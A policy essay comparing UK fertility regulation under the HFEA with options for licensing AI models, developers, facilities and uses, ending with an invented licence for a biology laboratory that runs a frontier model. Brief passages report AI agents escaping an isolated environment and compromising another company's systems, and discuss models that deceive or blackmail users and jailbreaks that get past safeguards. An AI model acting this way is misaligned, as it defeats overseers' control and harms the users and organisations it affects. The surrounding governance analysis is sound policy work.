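# Licensing the sites, operators and uses of advanced AI: the evidence from UK fertility regulation

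## What a licence can attach to: a product, an operator, a place or a use

Most proposals to license advanced AI would license the model, much as a medicines regulator approves a drug before a company may sell it. A government could also license the organisation that runs a model, the place where it runs, or the particular job that the organisation gives it. The United Kingdom has licensed the operator, place and use, rather than the product, in fertility treatment and embryo research since 1991. A British clinic that offers in vitro fertilisation (IVF) holds a licence to do certain things with human eggs, sperm and embryos, on its own premises and under a named supervisor.

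A licence permits something that the law otherwise forbids, so the prohibition has to come first. Under section 3 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, nobody may create a human embryo outside the body "except in pursuance of a licence", and section 4 applies the same rule to storing eggs and sperm. The licence carries conditions. For example, a clinic must let the regulator's staff in at any reasonable time to inspect its equipment and records. The regulator can also suspend or revoke the licence.

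Registration is less demanding than licensing. People who do a certain kind of work give their names to an authority, which keeps a list and usually cannot refuse anyone who fills in the form properly. Certification is a statement, often from a private body, that a person or thing meets a standard; a firm without the certificate may lose customers but breaks no law. Liability requires no permission in advance, because a court makes whoever caused harm pay for it afterwards. Official names are a poor guide to these categories. English hospitals "register" with the Care Quality Commission and British airlines hold an air operator "certificate", but working without either is an offence, so both are licences in substance.

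Fertility regulation could have gone no further than a register. *Infertility*, a chapter of Graham's (2021) biography of the philosopher Mary Warnock, describes a 1972 symposium at which the theologian Gordon Dunstan suggested some sort of register of births from donor insemination. This would have let the state see what was happening without giving anyone the power to stop it. The sociologist Hilde Himmelweit wanted the practitioners to register too.

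### Four objects of a licence

Medicines are the familiar example of product approval. The manufacturer submits its trial results, and if the regulator decides the drug is safe and effective enough to sell, any pharmacy can stock it. The approval attaches to the drug, and a British doctor may even prescribe it for a condition that the approval does not mention.

An airline's licence belongs to the operator. The Civil Aviation Authority looks at how the company maintains its aircraft, trains its crews and manages safety, and a rival without a certificate may not sell seats even on an identical plane. A site licence applies to a particular place. In England a laboratory needs a licence to hold live foot-and-mouth virus, and much depends on whether that building can contain it. An activity licence covers a named kind of work, whatever tools the staff use. A provider in England needs the Care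 Quality Commission's permission to carry out "surgical procedures", whether with a scalpel or a surgical robot, but the surgeon does not apply again for each operation.

Existing regimes combine several kinds of licence. Aviation regulators approve aircraft types, airlines and airports, and also license pilots. In Britain, experiments on live animals require separate licences for the establishment, the project and the scientist. A licensing regime for AI can also combine them, but its designers must decide which kind to rely on most.

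### How a frontier model reaches its users

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Being general-purpose matters for licensing because the same model can draft a letter, write software and summarise a patient's notes. The model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer, the organisation that trains the model, runs huge quantities of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the numbers a little at each step to improve the model's predictions. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

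Many people then use the model through the developer's own chatbot. Businesses and public bodies often use it through a paid connection, which lets their software send a request to a data centre, where the model runs and returns an answer. Suppose a software company builds a note-taking tool on such a connection and sells it to a hospital, where doctors use it to write up consultations. The hospital is the operator ("deployer" in EU law), meaning the organisation that runs a model for a purpose and is responsible for that use. A deployment is one model used by one operator, in one setting, for stated purposes, and a single frontier model can have thousands of deployments.

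Some uses bypass this chain. In internal deployment, a developer uses its own model inside the company, for instance to write code or run experiments. This may happen long before a public release, or without one. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file, so anyone can download it and run it on their own hardware, and no one can recall the copies.

| The licence attaches to | AI counterpart | Point at which permission is necessary |
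|---|---|---|
| Product | The model | Before sale or release, which may come after months of internal deployment |
| Operator | The company, hospital or agency that runs the model | Before the organisation puts any model to work |
| Place | A laboratory, data centre or other controlled facility | Before work starts at that facility |
| Use | A named kind of work, such as reading medical scans | Before a deployment for that purpose |

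Licensing a place is harder to apply to AI than to fertility treatment. In a fertility clinic the embryo, the incubator and the embryologist are usually in the same building, so a visiting inspector can see the work. The hospital's note-taking tool may run on rented machines in another country. Licensing the data centre would give a regulator little control over what happens in the consulting room, and licensing the hospital's premises would not cover the machines.

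### The founding of the fertility regulator

In IVF, an embryologist fertilises an egg outside the body and a doctor places the resulting embryo in the womb. The first baby conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in Oldham in 1978. Four years later the government asked Warnock to chair a committee of inquiry into the new techniques. Graham reports that the committee's call for evidence drew about 400 responses, and much of the disagreement among its members concerned surrogacy and embryo research.

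The committee's findings, the Warnock Report, came out in July 1984. Lord Glenarthur, a junior health minister, outlined its main proposals to the House of Lords that October (Hansard, *HL Deb 31 October 1984 vol 456 cc524-31*). The first was a statutory body to license and inspect all infertility services that used the new techniques and all research on human embryos. The committee wanted the body to have a lay majority and a lay chair, so that neither scientists nor churches could capture it.

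Legislation took another six years. In the meantime the profession licensed itself through the Voluntary Licensing Authority, which the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up in 1985. It took applications from clinics and research centres but had no statutory basis. The government introduced its bill in November 1989. Opening the second-reading debate in the Lords that December, the Lord Chancellor, Lord Mackay, praised the voluntary body as fully competent at regulating and monitoring clinics, according to Hansard's *HL Deb 07 December 1989 vol 513 cc1002-114* (1989). The bill became law in November 1990. The new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), dates from 1991, according to the government's *Independent review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* (2023), and the licensing provisions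 were fully in force from August 1991.

The HFEA grants licences for treatment, for the storage of eggs, sperm and embryos, and for individual research projects. An amendment in 2007 added businesses that help women to conceive without giving medical treatment. Each licence attaches to a person, a place and a use. Section 16 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* requires an applicant to designate an individual, the Person Responsible, to supervise the work. Section 12 ties the work to the licensed premises, except for some tasks that outside contractors perform. The type of licence determines what work the clinic may do there. The nearest thing to a product rule is a ban on placing in a woman any embryo whose DNA has been altered, except under regulations aimed at serious mitochondrial disease, a group of inherited conditions.

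### Why Parliament licensed the work

IVF was poorly suited to product approval because it is a series of steps that clinic staff carry out on a patient's own cells, with no manufacturer to apply and no standard product to test. The same is true of most surgery, but Parliament did not set up a special authority for each new operation. It set one up for IVF because IVF involves embryos.

During the Commons debate of April 1990, the MP Tam Dalyell asked what was unsatisfactory about the existing law on embryo research. Kenneth Clarke, the Health Secretary, replied that each researcher was free to decide how far to let an embryo develop and what the research was for. He said an embryo should not count as "just another piece of human tissue" (Hansard, *HC Deb 02 April 1990 vol 170 cc914-85*, 1990). He also said an independent authority would do the licensing because ministers would otherwise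 face constant political pressure to take sides on medical and scientific questions.

The HFEA's chief executive gives much the same account four decades after the Warnock Report. *HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo* gives his reason why clinics must account for every embryo, which is that each can become a person. He describes the result as a bargain in which scientists and doctors could do their work so long as the state regulated it tightly. Warnock herself told the Lords in 2002 that the report should not have spoken of "respect" for embryos, since nobody can respectfully pour one down the sink. She thought Parliament should decide whether an early embryo deserves protection, since no experiment could answer that question. The licensing system has lasted without agreement on the embryo's moral status.

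Parliament did have to settle which purposes and limits to accept, and product approval has no obvious place for either. An embryologist may keep a three-day-old embryo in a dish for a patient's treatment under one licence. Research on the same embryo needs a different licence, and under the bill Lord Mackay described in Hansard, the regulator could allow it only if it seemed necessary or desirable for purposes such as treating infertility or understanding miscarriage. No licence can authorise anyone to keep an embryo after 14 days or after the primitive streak, the first visible sign of the body's layout, appears, whichever is sooner. The committee had preferred counting days to judging development because a count left less room for argument. In making the case for more research, Mackay put the success rate of IVF at only 10 to 20 per cent, which might have troubled a medicines regulator.

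Licensing also covered a narrow range of treatments. Clarke listed four: donor insemination, IVF, egg donation and embryo donation. Mackay pointed out that only a small proportion of childless couples needed them. Insemination with a partner's fresh, unprocessed sperm still requires no licence. Warnock reasoned that donor insemination takes so little skill that a ban would depend on people informing on their neighbours, which most would find objectionable in itself. In this respect, an open-weight model on a private machine looks more like home insemination than like IVF.

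### Who has compared fertility regulation with AI

The best-known comparison is in Verity Harding's book *AI Needs You* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from how politics handled the space race, IVF and the internet. Harding was a political adviser to Britain's deputy prime minister and later head of global policy at Google DeepMind. In her own summary, *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, she takes from these cases the hope that scientists, politicians and the public can steer a technology together, but she does not propose a licensing scheme. A review in the Morning Star notes that she discusses the Warnock committee alongside systems like ChatGPT.

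Williams, in *Book Review*, written for Exeter Cathedral, doubts how far one country's experience can guide a global industry and worries about how long Britain took to regulate. His worry about the delay is partly justified, since the HFEA started 13 years after Louise Brown's birth. But voluntary licensing began within a year of the Warnock Report, so only licensing with legal force took that long.

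Legal scholars treat the HFEA as a model for other fields, though mostly within medicine and biology. Cave, a law professor at Durham, calls Warnock's scheme a regulatory model relevant to other ethically charged science. *The Legacy of the Warnock Report* (2021) describes the model as a body at arm's length from ministers that issues licences backed by criminal sanctions, and finds that it has since spread to other areas of medical practice. The chapter also warns that the committee did not foresee a lucrative fertility market. That warning seems at least as relevant to AI, where money was involved from the start.

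Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal to copy HFEA licensing for AI. The campaign group ControlAI comes close in one respect, as its UK plan includes an "application licence" for developers who build on an already licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless the application made the model significantly more capable. Because that test concerns what the modified model can do, a hospital and a debt collector running the same unmodified model would get the same decision, whereas a fertility clinic has to tell its regulator what it intends to use embryos for.

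## The arguments for and against licensing uses instead of models

Fertility law licenses specific purposes because Parliament accepted some uses of embryos and rejected others. Whether AI law should do the same depends on where the harm comes from. A regulator can act against a hospital that relies too heavily on a flawed diagnostic tool. But if a model can help almost anyone make a biological weapon, the regulator has to act before the model is released or leaked. People often disagree about what to license because they have different harms in mind.

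### Licensing the model

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued for licensing models at a time when the most advanced ones cost tens of millions of dollars to create. Its 24 authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had three concerns: a model can turn out to have dangerous abilities that nobody expected, users keep finding ways round the safeguards in a released model, and a model can spread quickly. In February 2023, for example, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Rules on how hospitals and banks use AI do not cover the criminals who might obtain such a copy.

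The group discussed requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps a second licence to develop one. They thought licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023 and reserved it for the highest risks. Their deployment licence would work like drug approval. To get a development licence, a company might have to protect its model from theft and assess the risks before it starts training. They compared licensing to, among other things, the American rules on dangerous pathogens, which require most people who hold the pathogens to register, follow handling rules and accept inspections. Those rules are closer to the licensing of fertility clinics than to drug approval. In a footnote, the group added that a government could license "either the activity or the entity" at both stages. The best-known proposal for licensing models therefore also allowed for licensing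 the activity of training them.

British policy leaves AI to existing regulators, who deal with it at the point of use. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (August 2026), objects that many regulators then solve the same problem in different ways. If the government wants chatbots to resist jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, it can ask the handful of companies that build the models or the thousands of businesses that buy access to them, which have neither the expertise nor the means to do this. Ritchie adds that only developers can prevent some harms, such as a model starting sexual conversations with children. He wants model rules in addition to use rules, and compares this with the law on cars, which covers both seatbelts and driving.

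His argument is strongest for requirements that are the same for every use, as resistance to jailbreaks more or less is, but it does not help with requirements that vary by use. An error rate that is acceptable in a tool for drafting letters could kill people in one that sets insulin doses, and the developer may not know which way its model will be used. Anderljung and colleagues accept this, writing that harmfulness "may depend almost entirely on context" that the developer cannot see.

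*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a more detailed plan for approving models, based on aircraft certification. The regulator would authorise any training run above a computing threshold and draw up requirements with the developer during training. It would allow release once experiments showed that the model met them. The paper credits aircraft certification with the safety of American air travel, but American airlines and pilots need licences too, so the safety record cannot show how much approving the aircraft contributed. The paper also admits that a developer could get round the scheme by using an unapproved model internally.

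### Why drug approval fits AI badly

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, has written a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. They find that frontier AI lacks several conditions that make this work for drugs. They barely discuss licensing deployments, but a regulator who tried it would face most of the same difficulties.

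Drug approval needs a product that stays the same. Thousands of patients take the same molecule, so a regulator can pool their experience. A model changes whenever someone retrains it on new data or connects it to other software, and nobody has settled how much change makes a new model. If regulators license uses instead, they must decide where one use ends and another begins. When a supplier swaps the model inside a hospital's note-taking tool, the hospital is still taking notes, so its permission can stand, although the old test results may no longer apply. If the tool starts to suggest diagnoses, the hospital has arguably changed its use. A health regulator is better equipped to judge that than to judge when a model becomes new, so exchanging one problem for the other is probably worthwhile.

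Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. They have decades of data on liver damage, for instance, and can estimate its probability. For frontier models, even the list of possible harms is incomplete. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, but testers mostly find the problems they think to test for. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A deployment licence removes this difficulty for some uses. A hospital can test a scan-reading tool on a thousand old scans whose diagnoses it knows, which is close to a drug trial. The difficulty remains for a kind of cyberattack that has never happened, because testers have no comparable set of known answers.

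Some ordinary uses of AI also lack an agreed standard. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. To license hiring software, someone would have to choose among them.

The chain of companies between a model and its users also complicates the licensing of uses. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of approving deployers' activities instead of, or as well as, developers', but note that deployers tend to have less expertise and money and often cannot see the developer's confidential information. A deployment licence settles who is responsible for the result, but it moves the burden of proof to the organisation with the least evidence. The regulator could require a deployer such as a hospital to obtain the developer's test results, but while a large hospital group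 might get them, a village surgery would probably have to accept what the supplier offered.

An approval system also depends on detecting people who ignore it. Drug companies are easy to detect because their products pass through clinical trials, prescribers and insurers. A developer can train a model without telling anyone, although the largest training runs use so much computing power that data-centre companies could report them. Licensing deployments largely removes this problem for hospitals and banks, which deal with the public from known addresses, but not for private individuals or a developer's unreleased models. Regulators would also have many more organisations to watch. American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, which gives some idea of how many staff close supervision can require.

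Product approval also gives a regulator less leverage once the product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had committed to. An operator who can lose a licence should have more reason to finish such work. However, drug companies have a similar incentive, because they will want the regulator to approve their next product, and that incentive evidently wasn't enough to get most of the studies done.

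Carpenter and Ezell still do not rule out approval for AI. The 1906 American drugs law let inspectors remove products from the market but not block them beforehand. *Certified Safe* recounts that Congress added that power in 1938, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Reliable trial methods took decades longer to develop. Governments could similarly use lighter regulation of AI to learn what to test for. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge the risk that the first serious failure could be hard to recover from.

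### Regulating the company

Another approach is to regulate the company, as governments do with banks. Regulators supervise the bank itself because its products change constantly and bad management can quickly make a safe product dangerous. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes the same for the companies that develop the most powerful AI. Its sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current year. The threshold could instead count only spending on computing power.

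They prefer a spending test partly because technical tests go out of date. SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that the governor vetoed, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from the same year, almost certainly fell below that line, yet it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It was a new kind of model that does better when it spends more computing time on an answer, which a limit on training does not count. The computing used in training is also hard to measure. A company may have to restart a failed run, or use one model to write practice material for another, and the law would have to specify which of these calculations count.

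Supervising the company also covers dangers that don't come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that fails to guard a valuable algorithm, which a foreign government then steals. Another developer might own a highly capable model that contains little information about biological weapons and a weaker one that contains a lot, and the danger would come from running them together. A company-wide rule also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model, because the developer reports regularly on any dangerous abilities it has found in whatever it is training, storing or running.

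A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related firms as one, and that with so few frontier developers the trick would be easy to spot. They concede that they have no very good answer to dangerous abilities spreading to cheaper models and smaller firms, apart from strengthening society's defences.

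The fertility regime has no spending threshold. A clinic that wants to create a single embryo needs the same kind of licence as a national chain, because Parliament objected to unsupervised work on embryos at any scale. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending threshold makes sense if only the largest developers create the danger. It would not cover a hospital that misuses a diagnostic tool, and they do not intend it to. They also do not insist on licensing. The options they mention range from disclosure duties to something like nuclear regulation, with a licence for each site and continuous inspection.

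Another possibility is to license individuals. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, would require engineers to hold a licence before building commercial AI products, with the profession setting standards and policing itself. She argues that engineers either do not know how to build better systems or have employers who tell them not to. Professional standards might help an engineer refuse such instructions, but they would do little to stop a hospital from buying a good tool and using it badly.

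### Licensing the use

Supporters of use-based regulation point out that the models are general-purpose. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2024), compared a model's creator with the developer of a web browser or word processor, who cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm. He wanted governments to regulate high-risk applications in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice, partly because he expected liability for creators to leave AI development to big companies. In Fortune (2026), the computer scientist Ion Stoica argued that no one could certify an AI system for every tool and setting it might be used with, since some of the tools do not exist yet. He would treat AI more like driving or practising medicine, with continuous evaluation in real use.

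The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, points out that the law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer but has no special regime for making hammers. This is an argument for liability rather than for licensing uses, because nobody needs permission to use a hammer either. It also depends on comparing AI to a hammer rather than to something like a pathogen. The American pathogen rules apply whatever the holder intends, and few people would be content to rely on lawsuits after an outbreak.

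The IEEE Spectrum article *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use* comes closer to the fertility system. It proposes tiering regulation by risk and confining hazardous functions to licensed facilities and verified operators. This combination of place, operator and use is similar to that in an HFEA licence.

Rules on uses can also outlast a particular technology. Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, an American health-privacy law that predates the widespread use of algorithms in healthcare and now governs how AI tools handle patient data.

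In Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, Ball cites another writer's argument that regulating only use may sound friendlier to business but often covers far more. As an example, Ball and Ramakrishnan give HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to jobs and to services such as banking or healthcare. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a business advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed both documents, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

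A fertility-style licence would avoid some of this breadth. The 1990 Act names physical acts, such as creating an embryo or storing sperm, and a clinic knows whether it is doing them. Some uses of AI, such as reading chest X-rays, are nearly as distinct, but "using AI in recruitment" is much vaguer. Lawmakers also cannot foresee every dangerous use of a general-purpose model. Parliament avoided this problem for embryos by starting from a ban, but no government is likely to ban all use of AI and then license exceptions. The fertility approach should therefore transfer best to work that is already clearly defined and regulated.

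The IEEE Spectrum article also makes a free-speech argument for regulating use in the United States. The First Amendment limits the government's power over expression, and in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that it protects computer source code. A law against publishing a model without permission would be troublingly close to requiring a licence to publish. The weights may get less protection than the code, since people don't read them to learn what someone else thinks.

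However, rules on uses can also fail on free-speech grounds. Curl and Rozenshtein report that federal courts blocked laws in California and Hawaii against election deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings) because the laws might deter parody and satire. The free-speech argument favours licensing uses mainly when the use is not speech, such as running a power station. The argument is weaker in Britain, where human-rights law permits proportionate restrictions on expression.

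### When harm depends on context

Diagnostic tools illustrate the strongest case for licensing uses instead of models. Suppose a model that reads scans misses 5 cancers in every 100. At one hospital, a radiologist who would miss 10 in 100 alone also reads every scan. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same cancer 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 of the time, or one in 200. A second hospital that uses the same model but sends patients home based on its results alone would miss 5 in 100, ten times as many.

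In practice the first hospital would do worse than one in 200, because some tumours are hard for anyone to see and a busy radiologist may come to trust the tool. How much worse depends on the hospital's staffing and habits. An inspector could investigate those on a visit, but testing the model alone would show only the 5 in 100.

Licensing uses will not restrain someone who steals a model's weights or a criminal who downloads an open-weight model, because neither will apply for a licence. Harm can also begin before there is a customer to license. According to LawAI (2026), OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated computing environment in July 2026 and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

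Ball and Ramakrishnan add the case of a model that deceives or blackmails its users. Such a tendency would probably arise in training, and users would be unlikely to detect it. Licensing users would therefore make the likely victims responsible for preventing the harm.

Some models are too dangerous for general release but still useful to the right people. Anthropic decided in 2026 that its Mythos model was one, because of its hacking abilities, and chose which businesses would get early access to prepare their defences. This was in effect a private licensing scheme for operators. Ritchie complains that American executives made this choice when a regulator answerable to Parliament should have. Context still mattered, since a bank needs the same ability to find holes in its own software as an attacker does. But Anthropic could be selective only because it held the weights and could refuse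 everyone else. IEEE Spectrum's licensed facilities would work only under the same condition. A government that wants to confine a hazardous function to approved operators therefore also needs a rule requiring the developer to guard the model.

Some proposals would license more than one kind of thing. ControlAI, whose British plan appeared in the previous section, also has an American plan, which would license data centres that can perform more than 10^17 calculations a second. Roughly a hundred of the H100 chips that Nvidia launched in 2022 can reach that speed, so the licence would cover some fairly modest facilities. Application developers would need a separate licence and would have to declare their intended purpose and sector, which makes the American plan closer to fertility regulation than the British one.

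As a general rule, Curl and Rozenshtein advise identifying the harm precisely and then the actor best placed to prevent it. Applying this advice to the cases above gives a different answer for each unit.

| Unit licensed | Risks it can reach | Risks it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Weak safeguards that every customer inherits; dangerous abilities that testers find before release | Careless use of a sound tool; harm during internal deployment, if approval comes only at release |
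| Developer | Theft, sabotage, internal deployment, dangerous combinations of models | Firms below the spending threshold; bad practice at hospitals and other operators |
| Place | Poor physical security; large unapproved training runs | What a distant customer does with the answers |
| Use by an operator | Unsuitable purposes, poor supervision, staff who trust the tool too much | Thieves and others who never apply; hidden flaws that arise in training |

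In the bottom row, use begins with the customer, but the law could define it more widely. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards should cover risky private uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Parliament could treat training a frontier model, storing its weights and running it internally as activities that each need a licence. It already requires a licence for embryo research, even though the embryos never reach a patient. Under this approach, the developer would hold a licence for its own work and the hospital for its use of the finished model. Someone would still have to decide which training runs are large enough to need a licence, which would bring back the difficulties with computing thresholds.

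## How a fertility licence is built, and what an AI equivalent would contain

Some work with embryos is illegal in Britain even with a licence. Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, nobody may place a human embryo in an animal or treat a patient with eggs from a foetus. Clinics may not help parents choose a child's sex unless there is a particular risk of a serious condition that mainly affects one sex, such as haemophilia. The HFEA cannot waive these bans. Ministers can change the rules on testing embryos, but Parliament barred them from using that power to allow sex selection for any reason except the child's health.

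### What the licence allows

Other work is lawful only under the right kind of licence. A treatment licence can cover creating embryos, processing them, placing them in a woman and training staff. It can also cover mixing a man's sperm with a hamster's egg to test the sperm, as long as the laboratory destroys the result by the two-cell stage. Each research project needs its own licence, so a hospital that treats patients and runs two embryo research projects needs three licences. Storage can be licensed separately or as part of a treatment or research licence.

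Under Schedule 2 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, each activity authorised by a treatment licence must also seem to the HFEA "necessary or desirable for the purpose of providing treatment services", meaning medical services that help women to carry children. The word "desirable" makes this test fairly easy to pass. For example, IVF can work with a three-day-old embryo, so a clinic does not need to grow embryos for five days, but the extra time helps the embryologist to choose one that is developing well. No particular success rate is required.

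Research has to meet a stricter test. A project must serve a purpose that the law recognises, and researchers must also satisfy the HFEA that they need to use embryos. The HFEA's *Regulatory principles for licensed centres* allow such research only where there is "no viable alternative". Parliament allows clinics to test embryos before treatment for only five purposes. One is to find out whether the future child could donate cord blood or bone marrow to a seriously ill brother or sister.

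### The premises and the people

A licence cannot cover sites in different places, so a company with eight clinics needs eight licences. An outside laboratory that does some of a clinic's work, such as testing sperm, needs a written agreement with the clinic, and the HFEA must also be satisfied that the laboratory is suitable.

The licence holder can be a hospital trust, a company or an individual. The Person Responsible is always an individual, and may also be the licence holder. For a treatment licence, this person needs a degree in medicine or biology, or nursing qualifications that the HFEA accepts, and at least two years of relevant experience. The HFEA must also be satisfied about their character. To replace a Person Responsible who leaves, a clinic has to send the HFEA the candidate's CV and proof that they have completed the regulator's training programme for the role.

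Section 17 requires the Person Responsible to ensure that staff have suitable training and character, that equipment and working practices are proper, and that everyone follows the licence conditions. The Person Responsible must also ensure that, after a serious adverse event, the HFEA receives a report analysing the cause and the outcome. They do not have to do all this work personally, but they are accountable for it.

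### Conditions and the Code of Practice

Parliament wrote some licence conditions into the Act, and the HFEA cannot remove them. A clinic must keep proper records, for example, and before treating a woman it must consider the welfare of any child who may be born as a result. The welfare condition protects someone who is not the clinic's customer and does not yet exist. An AI licence could similarly require an operator to consider people who never use its system but may be affected by it.

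The HFEA adds standard conditions to every clinic's licence, and it can write a special condition for a single clinic. If it has concerns about a clinic's work with donors, for instance, it can require the clinic to stop that work while other treatment continues. The applicant and the Person Responsible must acknowledge the conditions in writing before the HFEA grants the licence.

Standard conditions are hard to change. The HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* (2023), which proposes reforms to the Act, explains that every clinic can challenge a change to all licences just as it could challenge a change to its own. The risk of one expensive dispute can deter the HFEA from making a change that nearly all clinics support. This would be a serious flaw in an AI licence, because its conditions would probably need updating far more often. A better law would let operators bring a single joint challenge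 to a general change, and the outcome would apply to all of them.

Many conditions use words such as "proper" and "suitable", which the HFEA explains in a Code of Practice. The HFEA must take the Code into account when it decides whether, say, a clinic's equipment was proper, though breaking the Code is not in itself an offence. The Code can be revised without a new Act, but the HFEA consults on each revision, and the health secretary must approve it and lay it before Parliament. A law on AI could likewise require "suitable" safeguards, and a code, revised as needed, could list which ones count as suitable.

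A treatment or storage licence can last up to five years and a research licence up to three. The HFEA usually limits treatment and storage licences to four years because it must inspect the premises at least every two years. A five-year licence would need visits by years two and four, and another for renewal in year five.

### From application to decision

The applicant sends the HFEA details of the premises, the proposed activities and the people in charge. The HFEA can put the application aside until the applicant supplies any missing information. Inspectors then visit the clinic and write a report, which normally recommends whether to grant the licence, for how long and on what conditions. The report and the clinic's response go to a panel of senior HFEA staff in routine cases, and to a Licence Committee made up of members of the Authority, the HFEA's governing board, in more difficult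 ones.

If the HFEA intends to refuse or to impose a condition of its own, it must first explain why. The applicant has 28 days to ask for a chance to respond, in writing or in person. If the HFEA then refuses, the applicant can require an appeals committee to decide the case afresh, and can then go to the High Court if the committee got the law wrong. Challenges are rare, but the HFEA finds them slow and costly, and says each stage can resemble a court case.

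The Act lets the HFEA delegate decisions to its staff, so it does not forbid inspectors from making them. But there are good reasons to keep inspecting and deciding separate. An inspector who had recommended a condition would be judging their own work if the clinic objected. A committee that reads reports on many clinics can also treat them more consistently than inspectors who each know a few. And some decisions are not technical. An embryologist can tell whether an incubator works, but is no better placed than anyone else to say whether a use of embryos is desirable.

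The Act gives the Authority the lay chair and lay majority that the Warnock committee wanted, but reserves at least a third of the other seats for doctors, embryo researchers and others from the field. A member with an interest in a licence must declare it and normally cannot take part in the decision, which has no effect if they do. An AI regulator would need such rules even more, because few people can test a frontier model well, and many of those who can have worked for a developer or might want to.

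### Weaknesses that the HFEA admits

According to the HFEA, clinics in the 1990s typically belonged to the National Health Service or to the doctors who ran them. Most clinics are now private, and many belong to large commercial groups. A Person Responsible who owned the clinic could presumably buy a better incubator, but one who works for a group may have to ask head office, and remains accountable if it refuses. The HFEA complains that the Act gives this person "onerous responsibilities" but no formal powers to change anything.

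The law also does not allow a deputy, or let the Person Responsible delegate the responsibilities. Some people hold the post at several clinics in the same group. The HFEA wants the law to allow deputies and a wider range of qualifications. It would deal with the lack of power through its criteria for approving a Person Responsible, and leave the details out of the Act.

The HFEA has little say over who owns a clinic. The Act requires a "suitable" licence holder but does not define the term. Nobody checks whether a private clinic is financially sound or who its shareholders are, although regulators make these checks on schools and care providers. If a clinic's licence ends, the HFEA can order the transfer of its frozen embryos and records, but it would be better to know beforehand that the clinic was running out of money.

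The same problems could easily arise with AI. A hospital might name a senior doctor as the responsible person for a diagnostic tool while its finance department chose the supplier and the supplier controlled the updates. The doctor would then be easy to blame for decisions that others made. A licence should therefore require proof that the responsible person can stop the system, and that someone else can do so when that person is away.

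### An illustration: a biology laboratory that uses a frontier model

The laboratory and licence in this example are invented. A British company runs biology experiments for drug firms. A client might want to know which of 300 versions of an enzyme best survives heating. A frontier model, running in its developer's data centre, plans the experiment and writes instructions for robots that measure and mix liquids. It then reads the results and plans the next round. Staff load the materials and approve each plan.

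Approving the model would settle only part of the risk. The same model could be writing the company's invoices, and it matters more here because it has robots, biological materials and paying clients with their own plans. A licence for this laboratory could look like this:

| Part of the licence | Illustrative terms | Closest rule for a fertility clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | One laboratory building; the developer's data centre may run the model under a written agreement that gives the regulator access to the relevant records | Named premises, with written agreements for outside contractors |
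| Permitted uses | Planning and running experiments on purified proteins and on listed harmless strains of bacteria and yeast, for clients whose identity the laboratory has checked | List of activities in a treatment licence |
| Excluded uses | Any work on listed dangerous pathogens; any attempt to make a microbe more infectious or more harmful | Bans that the HFEA cannot waive |
| Model versions | Two named versions, with the developer's safeguards switched on | "Proper equipment" |
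| Responsible person | A senior biologist who can stop the robots and disconnect the model without asking management, and a deputy with the same power | Person Responsible, though with no deputy and no formal powers |
| Access | Twelve named staff with individual logins; clients send requests to staff and never directly to the model | Staff of suitable character and training |
| Logs | Every request, plan, approval and robot instruction, kept for ten years where laboratory staff cannot edit them | Records that the clinic may not delete early |
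| Incident reports | Within 24 hours of any excluded experiment that the model plans or the robots begin, any robot run without approval, or any stolen login | Reports of serious adverse events, including every mix-up |
| Changes that need fresh approval | A new type of organism, a new building, a new responsible person, or letting the model run experiments without a person approving each plan | Application to vary the licence |
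| Length | Two years | Up to five years for treatment, three for research |

The list of permitted uses is modelled on the treatment licence because a research licence, which covers only one project, would be impractical. A contract laboratory might take on 60 projects a year and could not wait for a separate decision on each. The regulator could approve routine projects by type of work and keep single-project licences for anything that involves a pathogen.

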